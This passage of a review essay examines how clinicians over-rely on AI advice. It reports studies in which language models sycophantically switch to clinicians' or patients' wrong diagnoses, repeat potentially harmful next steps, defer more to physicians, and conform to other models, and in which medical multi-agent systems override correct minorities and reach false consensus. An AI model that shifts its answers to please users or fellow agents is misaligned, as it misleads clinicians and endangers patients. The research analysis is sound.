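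In the first experiment, the physicians limited their own evidence by leaving only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them little to compare the treated ones with. But they could still have compared treated patients across the two labels, who recovered at the same rate. On average, about 19 of the 27 treated patients labeled "highly sensitive" recovered, as did about 12 of the 17 with the other label.

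At the end of the first experiment, the physicians rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, above the neutral midpoint, although 60 outcomes had contradicted it. Their ratings did not predict how often they treated either group, so a team could not have identified its most susceptible members by asking who trusted the AI. The second experiment did not include this question.

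Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to defer. Doctors learn to work within tested classification systems and not to abandon them after a few patients, and these participants knew nothing else about the disease. This defence has some force, but the evidence against the label was not weak. If the unfavourable label had meant that only 40% of patients would recover with the drug, 12 recoveries among 17 treated patients would have been about 26 times as likely with a true rate of 70% as with a rate of 40%. However, the physicians did not know what rate the label implied, and they had to keep count in their heads.

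The objection to Qazi's trial applies here too, since no group received the same labels from another source. In two earlier experiments, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among internet volunteers without presenting the classification as an AI's. That suggests the label itself caused most of the effect, regardless of its supposed source.

### When the AI repeats the clinician's own error

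In the experiments so far, wrong advice could lead people away from a right answer. When the AI agrees with a clinician's wrong answer, the error is harder to notice because nothing on the screen gives the clinician a reason to look again.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had at least 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye before a sample goes for molecular testing, and they often disagree. If the estimate is too high, a laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour in it and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

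The experts judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with predictions from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of them. The researchers then selected cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points off. They counted the AI's advice as false confirmation if it was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. For example, if the true figure was 20% and the expert first said 35%, a prediction of 40% would count as false confirmation.

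A statistical model estimated how much the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction each contributed to the final answer. When the AI repeated the expert's error, its prediction had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's prediction was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts gave the AI more influence when it agreed with their mistake. They also reported more confidence in their answers when the AI's prediction was close to their own.

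These weights are less certain than they look. When two estimates are within 15 points of each other, it is hard to tell which one a person followed. The researchers also required the expert, the AI and the final answer to err in the same direction in the "agreeing" cases but not in the others, so the two sets differed in more than agreement. Nobody judged the images a second time without the AI, so we don't know how much the experts' estimates would have drifted anyway. The rise in confidence does not depend on the weights, and it is more worrying for meetings because a confident colleague is harder to contradict.

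Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Most of the physicians would presumably have kept their diagnosis without the AI, so it did not necessarily cause those errors. The harm is that they may have skipped checks they would otherwise have made, which neither study measured. False confirmation should also be more common with an AI that shifts towards what the clinician has already said.

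Clinicians can also dismiss an AI that contradicts them. In another study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, clinicians deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but did not change those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. Disagreement from the AI therefore lowers such a clinician's confidence less than agreement raises it.

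The pathologists made half of their judgements under time pressure, with a ten-second countdown that blurred the image before it ended. Under this pressure they relied on the AI more overall, but their reliance depended less on whether it agreed with them. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. Perhaps the pathologists had too little time to form a view of their own for the AI to confirm.

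*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that, in the same task, the AI changed a pathologist's mind about whether a sample was above or below 25% tumour cells in only 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected an error in 29 of these and overturned a right answer in 38, so the pathologists would have done slightly better to ignore the AI. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

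The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all assessments, whereas an over-reliance rate would count only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

### How much experience protects

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians to diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection, or a normal ear. The participants judged all the photographs without AI support, then immediately judged them again in a new order with an AI's probabilities beside each one. One of the researchers had invented the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

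Overall the advice helped, and accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three photographs with wrong advice, it fell in every group.

| Clinical experience | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

Wrong suggestions lowered the most experienced physicians' accuracy by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's, although Hedman and colleagues say these physicians were not misled. They base this on a ratio that appears to divide the right answers people gave up after wrong advice by the right answers they kept, and they treat only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The most experienced group's ratio was 0.9, which still means they gave up about 47% of their right answers, compared with about 58% among the students. Experience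 helped mainly because these physicians had more right answers to begin with.

Across all participants, those who were right before seeing wrong advice switched to a wrong answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). If Hedman and colleagues had counted these switches as a share of all assessments (5,439), as the pathology study did, the figure would have been 3%.

The study also includes 455 cases in which the participant and the AI were both wrong from the start. The participant's final answer was still wrong in 411 of them (90%). As in Rosenbacke's study, participants did not do a second reading without the AI, so it is unknown how many would have corrected themselves on their own.

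All the experiment's results on wrong advice come from three photographs, which is an obvious weakness. These photographs were also harder than the rest. Participants working alone got them right only 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. People may give up a right answer more easily when they are unsure of it.

Experience made more difference in an older mammography experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

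The order of judgements may explain part of the gap between the two experiments' results. Hedman's participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to a language model if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. This effect was clearer in experienced clinicians than the researchers had expected. In *From Tool to Teammate*, however, the order made no significant difference to clinicians' overall scores, and Hedman's participants gave up half their right answers even though they had judged first.

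Studies with other designs have found similar results to these experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes one in which a systematically biased AI misled clinicians. It is fairly well established that wrong advice makes individual clinicians less accurate and that experience does not fully protect them.

### What a colleague could change

No participant in any of these experiments had a colleague who could agree or disagree. *Do as AI say* lists this as a limitation, since a web-based test cannot easily recreate physicians' discussion of a patient. A colleague could notice the error, but Rosbach et al. cite a warning that a colleague can also do harm by affirming a wrong diagnosis, which makes the person who proposed it more confident.

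We can nevertheless use some of the results to predict what would happen in a team. If every member sees the same wrong advice, fewer will have the right answer when the discussion begins. Suppose three of Hedman's participants had formed a team and their errors were independent. On the photographs with wrong advice, the chance that at least one had the right answer would fall from 80% before they saw the advice to 57% afterwards. Both figures would be lower in practice, because the same photographs are hard for everyone.

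Agreement among the members would also become less informative. Hedman's participants never discussed the photographs, but with AI advice their agreement beyond chance rose from 0.39 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly agreed on right answers because the AI was usually right, but their answers were no longer independent.

Qazi's trial suggests a smaller effect if team members consult the AI privately. If each of three physicians had a 70% chance of looking at ChatGPT's advice, then in about two cases out of three, at least one of them would not have seen it. That physician's opinion would be an independent check. The team loses this check when someone puts the recommendation on the meeting-room screen.

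The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that a team will keep believing a wrong classification if all its members treat patients according to it. Pooling their experience would not help much, because everyone would have left the same kind of patient untreated. A member who had treated patients without regard to the label, or who had kept a written count of outcomes, could supply the missing comparison.

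In Hedman and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 6 on the photographs with wrong advice, both before and after seeing it, and at 4.3 on the other photographs after seeing the AI's answer. Wrong advice did not make them more confident, so a team chair who asked how certain people were might still hear some hesitation. If pathologists are typical, false confirmation would make hesitation harder to detect because it raises clinicians' confidence in their errors.

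None of the individual results predicts whether a team will over-rely on an AI more or less than its members do. Two physicians who both had the right answer before seeing wrong advice might each independently give it up 54% of the time, the rate among Hedman's participants. If they used the AI as a tiebreaker when they disagreed, as some of the COMPAS groups did, they would accept the error in 79% of cases. If a physician who kept the right answer could always persuade the other by pointing to the eardrum, they would accept it in 29%.

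## Experiments on AIs that agree with clinicians or with each other

In the experiments on wrong advice, the researchers fixed the AI's recommendations beforehand. In ordinary use, a physician can type her own diagnosis into a language model and ask for an assessment, and the answer may depend on what she typed. A hospital can also use several AIs at once, and they may influence one another before the team sees their answer. Most research on either situation tests models alone, with scripted or replayed input instead of a live clinician.

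### A model that has read the clinician's diagnosis

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answer towards what its user has said. Sometimes the shift is obvious, as when a model withdraws a correct diagnosis and apologises. It is harder to notice when the model includes the clinician's suggestions in what looks like its own analysis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) calls this second form content steering and uses the word sycophancy only for open agreement.

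One study tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models were run with different amounts of reasoning before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. In other runs, it also received a clinician's list and was told to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

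When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 versions improved. When the clinician's list omitted it, the models included it 5.4 points less often, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 versions. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

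Part of the gain from the correct list may be copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, because that list contained the answer. The incorrect list only omitted the answer, so a model could still supply it. These averages therefore don't show that models gain more from good input than they lose from bad.

The incorrect lists also contained next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose. Clinicians rated 246 of these as potentially harmful. Of the steps rated as likely to cause or hasten death, the models on average repeated 32% at least once in 20 runs and 5% in more than half of the runs. The 5% figure is closer to what a physician who asks once would face.

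To check the result on real clinicians' reasoning, the researchers gave GPT-4o 92 lists that clinicians had written during the *From Tool to Teammate* trial. When the clinician's list was sound, the model's diagnoses shared at least three items with it in 79.4% of runs, compared with 8.3% when the model was not given the list. No clinician took part in a conversation. GPT-4o was among the most easily influenced models in the main experiment, so the shift may be smaller with newer models.

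### What the model's agreement is worth

Suppose a surgeon tells a language model that her team suspects lymphoma, and the model ranks lymphoma as the most likely diagnosis. It might have done so anyway, or only because she mentioned it, and the answer looks the same either way. If she then tells the tumour board that the AI agrees, the board may count the team's opinion twice.

The earlier formula for deference also applies when the model defers to the team. In the worked example, a model that adopts the team's answer in half of their disagreements lowers the reliability of an agreed answer from 94% to 86%. The surgeon is also in a worse position than someone who has deferred to an AI, because people may know when they have changed their own minds, but she cannot see when the model has changed its answer to match hers.

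A model should reconsider its answer when a specialist points out a diagnosis it missed. In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues tested whether models change their answers more readily when the specialist is right. They first asked each model to choose a final diagnosis. A scripted clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

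| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, standard version | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

The ratio, calculated here from the two reported rates, measures how strongly a model's change of answer suggests that the clinician is right. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's answer almost every time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was about four times as likely to switch when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong, but it kept its own wrong answer in nearly three-quarters of cases. The ratios are approximate because the cases a model first got wrong were probably harder than the ones it got right.

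The effect of giving reasons varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right answer more often when the clinician gave arguments for the wrong diagnosis (45.7%) than when she merely stated it (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, abandoning a right answer in 42.9% of cases with arguments and 73.9% of cases with bare assertions. A team therefore cannot assume that a model will resist an opinion given without evidence.

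In 20 of the 21 versions, a plausible wrong diagnosis persuaded the model more often than an implausible one. This is a problem for clinical teams because when experienced clinicians agree on a wrong diagnosis, it is probably a plausible one.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

A user's profession may also affect how often a model gives up a correct answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) asked five openly available models 500 medical questions and challenged their correct answers with false claims. The models gave in to 9.0% of challenges when the user was presented as a physician, 5.8% for a nurse and 5.1% for a layperson. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, and 1.23 times as high for a nurse.

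If this holds in a hospital, a language model could reinforce the hierarchy on a ward round. If a consultant and a nurse each asked it to check the same mistaken belief, the consultant would be more likely to hear that she was right. But the experiment used only false claims, so it doesn't show whether the extra deference to physicians does more good than harm when physicians are usually right.

The models gave in much less often than most of those in Lopez's second experiment. One likely reason is that Ping and colleagues used factual questions, such as those on public health websites, while the journal's cases are hard even for specialists. Whether a model gave in also depended more on the question than on the model. A hospital that tests a model on easy questions could therefore seriously underestimate how often it will agree with a mistaken team.

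Models can also adopt a patient's mistaken belief, sometimes even an implausible one. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient believed she had a syndrome that the researchers had invented, and within one turn a small model replaced its correct top diagnosis with that syndrome.

### Several AIs advising one person

A clinician who distrusts one AI's agreement might consult several. *More Isn't Always Better* tested how people respond to advice from multiple AIs, using 348 Japanese online workers and no clinicians. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each prediction, participants gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation, and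 then gave a final answer. Every AI was right 70% of the time.

In two of the three tasks, three AIs helped participants more than one did. Accuracy on the income task, for example, rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs did not lead to significantly better decisions than one in any task. The researchers attribute this partly to confusion when the panel split three to two, since participants' accuracy did not improve in those cases and their confidence fell.

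Overlap in the AIs' errors may also have limited the benefit. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. But the AIs were all simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so each additional one probably added less new information than an independent AI would have.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect than the panel's size. The table covers only panels of three, in cases where the majority contradicted the participant's first answer.

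| Task | Gave up a right answer: unanimous panel | Gave up a right answer: one AI dissented | Corrected a wrong answer: unanimous panel | Corrected a wrong answer: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

When a single AI dissented, people abandoned a right answer about half as often. They were also less willing to correct a wrong one, so over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose. In the reoffending and dating tasks, people were about as likely to give in to a unanimous panel when it was wrong as when it was right.

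This resembles Asch's finding that one dissenter greatly weakened a majority's influence, although in his experiment the subjects' errors fell by three-quarters. The comparison is imperfect because a dissenter in a panel of three also reduces the majority from three to two, and that change alone made a large difference in Asch's experiment. In panels of five, where a dissenter still leaves a majority of four, the share of people who switched to the majority's answer fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The smaller fall on income was not statistically significant.

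Whether the AIs agreed depended on the case and was not assigned by the researchers. AIs tend to agree on easy cases, so part of the difference may be due to easier cases. A stronger test would show different participants the same case and the same majority answer, with a dissenter for only some of them.

Participants reported little pressure from the AIs, rating it between 1.1 and 1.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6. Some mentioned pressure in their comments, though, and one wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring." Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. These results suggest that the influence was mainly informational, with people treating the AIs' agreement as evidence. But self-reports are weak support for that, because people tend to underestimate how much they conform.

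A unanimous panel also made people more confident, while a divided one usually made them less confident. This could matter as much to a clinical team as the answer itself, because a physician who consults three AIs before a meeting and finds that they agree may argue for their answer more firmly than she would have argued for her own.

### Simulated tumour boards

In that experiment the AIs gave their advice separately. Developers have also built medical multi-agent systems, in which language models play the members of a clinical team and discuss a case before giving a joint answer. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a moderator recruits several "specialists", each of which gives a first diagnosis. The specialists then read one another's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. Another model summarises each round, and the moderator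 makes the final decision.

Such a system can produce a record that looks like the minutes of a tumour board. But the specialists may all be copies of one model with different instructions, and copies share the same training and many of the same mistakes. A "radiologist" and a "pathologist" of this kind are much less independent than two physicians with different training.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how medical multi-agent AI systems reach agreement. Their method, MedAgentAudit, began with 3,600 discussion records from six systems. They analysed 720 of these in detail and identified ten recurrent types of failure. Two clinical experts reviewed another 360 records and found no further types. An AI auditor then looked for the ten failures in 14,400 new runs on medical questions. Half of the question sets included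 images.

| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Reporting a finding that the case did not support | 16.6% |
| | Neglecting or misreading the required type of input, such as an image | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Choosing specialists unsuited to the question | 22.7% |
| | Giving generic answers without specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| | Repeating first opinions without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
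| | Leaving a conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| Final decision | Overriding a correct minority | 5.1% |
| | Accepting an opinion because of the agent's role | 28.8% |
| | Overlooking contradictory reasons for the same answer | 5.5% |
| | Changing the conclusion between rounds without new findings | 18.5% |

The 98.4% figure is striking but hard to interpret, because repeating a first opinion does no harm if that opinion was right. The figure for overriding a correct minority may understate the problem, because its denominator includes cases in which no correct minority existed. As with over-reliance, measuring how often this error occurs requires counting only the cases in which it was possible.

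The individual cases show how a discussion can lose information. In one, a radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain image, but the final answer followed the majority, two other agents that had called them normal. In another, two specialists kept the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the system overruled them because the agent labelled "Radiology" disagreed. The system did not re-examine the image in either case.

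Agreement could also hide disagreement about the reasons. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the summary described these as differences in terminology. A physician who read only the summary would have had no reason to check which rule was correct.

Accepting an opinion because of the agent's role rose from 35% of the first summaries to 69% of the third. This does not prove that longer discussion makes the systems more deferential, because if easy cases end early, those that reach a third round will be harder and more of them will contain a disagreement to settle.

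All the rates depend on the AI auditor, and medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they checked. The systems answered exam-style questions with no clinicians involved, so the study cannot show whether physicians would have noticed these failures. It does show that agents can reach a consensus without examining the evidence again. The discussions also did not reliably improve accuracy. Some systems did better than the same model working alone, but many did worse when the model was already strong.

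Wang and colleagues had earlier found "silent agreement", in which agents settle on an answer without any real discussion. In two systems built on older models, this happened on 61% to 89% of hard questions. They report a significant association with wrong answers, but silent agreement was only slightly more common among wrong answers than overall in three of their four comparisons, and slightly less common in the fourth. They also compare it to groupthink, but the resemblance is superficial because Janis's theory concerns stress and loyalty in a close group of people.

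### Models that follow other models

The medical audits show that agents often fail to correct one another, but they don't show whether an agent would have answered differently on its own. Researchers can test this by adapting Asch's method and giving a model the same question with and without other participants' answers.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4. The models filled the gap in a sentence, such as one about the "relentless" destruction of the rainforest. The researchers asked each question 100 times to measure how answers attributed to other participants changed the probability of each word.

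When the others chose a word that the model sometimes chose by itself, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 points with ten. Most of the increase came with the first five participants. When the others chose a word with a very different meaning, the model almost never adopted it. All six models conformed, but to different degrees. With ten other participants, Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted by 73 points towards a word it sometimes chose by itself, and Claude Opus 5.5 shifted by 33.

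Several words could fit each gap, so a shift was not necessarily a mistake. But the pattern matches the clinical experiment by Lopez and colleagues, in which plausible wrong diagnoses were the most persuasive. Agents in a simulated tumour board may easily persuade one another to switch between two similar diagnoses, such as two similar lymphomas, while rejecting an absurd suggestion. If so, a hospital that tests such a system with obvious errors will learn little about how it handles subtle ones.

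*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on non-clinical questions with a single correct answer. Each model saw the answers of seven other participants, who all made the same mistake. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, well below the rate among Asch's subjects. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their rate fell to 6.7%.

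The models conformed more often when told that the seven others were AIs like themselves (17.4% of the time) than when told that the others were human (11.8%). A model that reads opinions from both clinicians and other AIs might therefore give slightly more weight to those from the AIs, even though the AIs' errors are more likely to resemble its own.

The models differed most clearly from Asch's subjects when one participant gave the correct answer. When this dissenter belonged to the same group as the majority, the models conformed about as often as they had without a dissenter. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. An agent that finds the right diagnosis in a simulated tumour board may therefore fail to persuade the other agents, although showing its dissent to a physician might have made her hesitate.

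## Simulations, interviews and mock juries on disagreeing with an AI

A clinician who notices an AI's error helps the team only if they tell the others. Clinicians often have reasons to keep quiet, and an AI's output can strengthen or weaken those reasons. The evidence comes from filmed simulations, interviews, and experiments in which members of the public judged doctors who had overruled an AI.

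### Speaking up and authority gradients

Speaking up means choosing to voice a concern, an idea or information about a problem to someone who may be able to act on it. According to Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) in *Human-AI teaming*, hospital staff often stay silent because they fear embarrassment, doubt that what they know is valid, and worry about causing conflict or looking like a poor team player.

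A large difference in standing between junior and senior members (a steep authority gradient) makes it even harder to contradict a colleague. Speaking up may also achieve less for lower-ranking members, as staff in the two German intensive-care units reported.

An AI could make the authority gradient easier or harder to overcome. A night nurse who suspects sepsis can point to a high risk score if the consultant is dismissive. If the score is low and the consultant has just read it aloud, she has only her impression of the patient with which to challenge the score and the consultant.

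A team can lose the advantage of having several members if those who notice an AI's error stay silent. Suppose three clinicians each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an error. At least one will notice it in 66% of cases, but if each person who notices speaks up only 40% of the time, the team will hear an objection in just 32% of cases. That is hardly better than the 30% for one clinician deciding alone, who can act on her doubt without anyone's agreement.

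### Intensive-care teams and an adaptive ventilator

Bienefeld and colleagues filmed 180 intensive-care physicians and nurses during their yearly simulation training at a Swiss teaching hospital. They randomly assigned them to 45 teams of four. Some participants knew each other, but none had worked in the same team before. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with one of three life-threatening conditions: a heart attack with a blocked heart rhythm, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock.

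The AI was a ventilator that controlled the patient's breathing, continuously adjusting itself to measurements such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. Teams could reach the diagnosis without it, but its screen showed data that could help them. All the participants had used it for at least six months.

A student who did not know the hypotheses watched the videos and labelled each relevant action or remark, noting who did it, to whom and when. The labels covered asking a colleague for information, searching the ventilator's data, using other equipment, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up. A second student independently labelled a tenth of the data. The two students' agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 and was 0.79 for speaking up.

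Two senior physicians scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist of 29 to 34 items. The researchers divided the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams. For each group, they calculated whether one kind of behaviour directly followed another more or less often than expected by chance. In the table, positive values mean more often and negative values mean less often. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

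| First behaviour → next behaviour | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI → new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the AI → speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague → new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague → speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the higher-performing teams, consulting the ventilator tended to be followed directly by a new idea or an objection. In the lower-performing teams, neither link was significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.012 for the value of 1.55, but this is probably a misprint for 0.12. Asking a colleague was associated with fewer new ideas and objections in both sets of teams, although the last value in the table falls just short of significance.

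The two sets of teams did not differ significantly in how often they consulted the ventilator or spoke up, but they did differ in what happened after someone had looked at the screen. If both sets produced similar numbers of events, the gap for speaking up (5.09 versus 0.87) is too large to put down to chance, but the gap for new hypotheses (3.01 versus 1.55) could be due to chance.

### Why the simulation cannot show that the AI helped

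Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when the information behind it comes from an AI, because they can speak on its behalf and risk less personal blame. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their observational design cannot establish it. They did not decide who consulted the ventilator or when. A physician who already doubted her colleague's diagnosis may have looked at the screen to find support before objecting. More skilled teams may also be better at both reading a ventilator and challenging one another.

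The scenarios could also have affected the result, since ventilator data are more useful for finding a collapsed lung than for diagnosing a heart attack. If teams also scored higher in the lung scenario, more of the higher-performing teams would have had good reason to cite the ventilator. An experiment could settle this by giving ventilator data to only some of the teams in the same scenario.

The negative values for asking colleagues may arise because the analysis counted only the next behaviour. A question such as whether the patient's heart was already slow on arrival may just lead to another question, and the analysis missed any objection that came two steps later. These values are therefore not evidence that colleagues suppress dissent.

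A more serious limitation for collective over-trust is that the researchers defined speaking up as raising doubts about what teammates said or did, not about the AI. In their example, a team member rejects a suggested diagnosis because the ventilator's readings do not fit it. The study therefore offers some support for the idea that an AI can help a clinician disagree with colleagues, as a dissenting partner helped Asch's subjects, but it does not show whether anyone would have objected if the ventilator had been wrong.

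An AI that makes it easier to raise objections its data supports might make other objections harder to raise. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that if people "hide behind the technology", their own equally valid doubts could get lost. A team used to citing the AI's data may take less notice of someone who objects without any. The researchers also suggest that working with an AI could change how much a senior physician trusts a junior one. If a consultant trusts a resident more when the resident agrees with the software, a resident who disagrees with it will have a harder time persuading the consultant.

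Other research suggests that teams may discuss less when an AI is present. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* cites evidence that people in such teams rely on brief, task-focused exchanges and elaborate less on what they know. It recommends training clinicians to ask for information that only the AI holds, though they would presumably need as much encouragement to ask for information that only the nurse holds.

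### What clinicians say about themselves and their colleagues

Interviews can reveal pressures that are hard to see on video, but they cannot measure how often people give in to them.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers had to decide under time pressure whether each injured patient in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases, a display that summarised the patient's data in others, and the same display followed by a recommendation in the rest. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

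Participants made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support, without taking longer. They also preferred this version overall, but they were sharply divided over the recommendations. Some liked having a way to check their decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

Each participant worked alone online, so the experiment does not show what happens when people with these opposing views treat a patient together. A disagreement about the patient could easily become a disagreement about the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that recommendations may harm collaboration and providers' sense of control. They also describe an earlier study in which some intensive-care and emergency physicians preferred a summary of the data to a risk score that could challenge their authority. A senior physician can therefore see an AI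 as a rival to their authority. This might make seniors resist the AI's errors, but also resist a junior colleague who cites it correctly.

For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one developer of medical AI. Most were using, introducing or evaluating AI tools. A few had noticed over-reliance among colleagues. One said that when the AI has marked something, some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision instead of trusting their own assessment". The interviewees thought this happened partly because people trusted the AI more than themselves, and partly because clicking to accept a result was easier than checking it.

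People were more confident about their own behaviour. One participant never expected to trust an AI blindly and saw it as a way to confirm that they were on the right track. Deference may be easier to notice in a colleague than in oneself, since Asch's subjects underestimated how often they had conformed. But someone who watches a colleague accept an AI's mark cannot tell whether the colleague gave up a different opinion or already agreed. The remark about reviewers is therefore a reason to measure over-reliance, but it doesn't show how common over-reliance is.

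Some participants described becoming dependent on an AI over time. Clinicians might be anxious about using it at first and later feel uneasy about an examination it had not reviewed. Others described clinicians who reject help from effective algorithms because they want to reach the answer through their own knowledge.

Colleagues also influence one another's attitudes toward AI tools before any case comes up. Participants said that informal conversations about which tools worked best and how much time they saved helped people accept them. Radiologists in one department resisted an AI tool because nobody had told them about it early enough, and they stayed resentful even though other institutions had accepted the same tool. Over-trust and under-trust may therefore spread through a whole department, in which case its radiologists would not be judging the AI's reliability independently.

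### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrules an AI

Several of the cancer-care professionals said they remained responsible for errors. One participant said, "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". A doctor who expects to be blamed has to consider how a decision will look in court, including to people who know little about medicine.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them. One had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the other had missed a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether the jurors learned the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim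 (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, report these results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologists made the same mistakes in every version, but jurors blamed them more when they had contradicted a correct AI. Bernstein suggests that people tend to see AI as infallible. Telling jurors about the AI's errors made them more lenient, including towards radiologists who had disagreed with it.

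These jurors also judged with hindsight, because every patient in the experiment had the disease. Suppose only one in ten of an AI's alerts is correct. A radiologist who overrules all ten will be right nine times, but only the patient whose disease was missed is likely to sue. A jury that sees only that case cannot tell how often overruling the AI is reasonable.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later paper by members of the same group, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected verdicts. *Nature Health* published it, and Penn State announced it in March 2026. The 282 participants judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice. If equal numbers of participants judged each version, the true difference probably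 lies between 11 and 33 percentage points.

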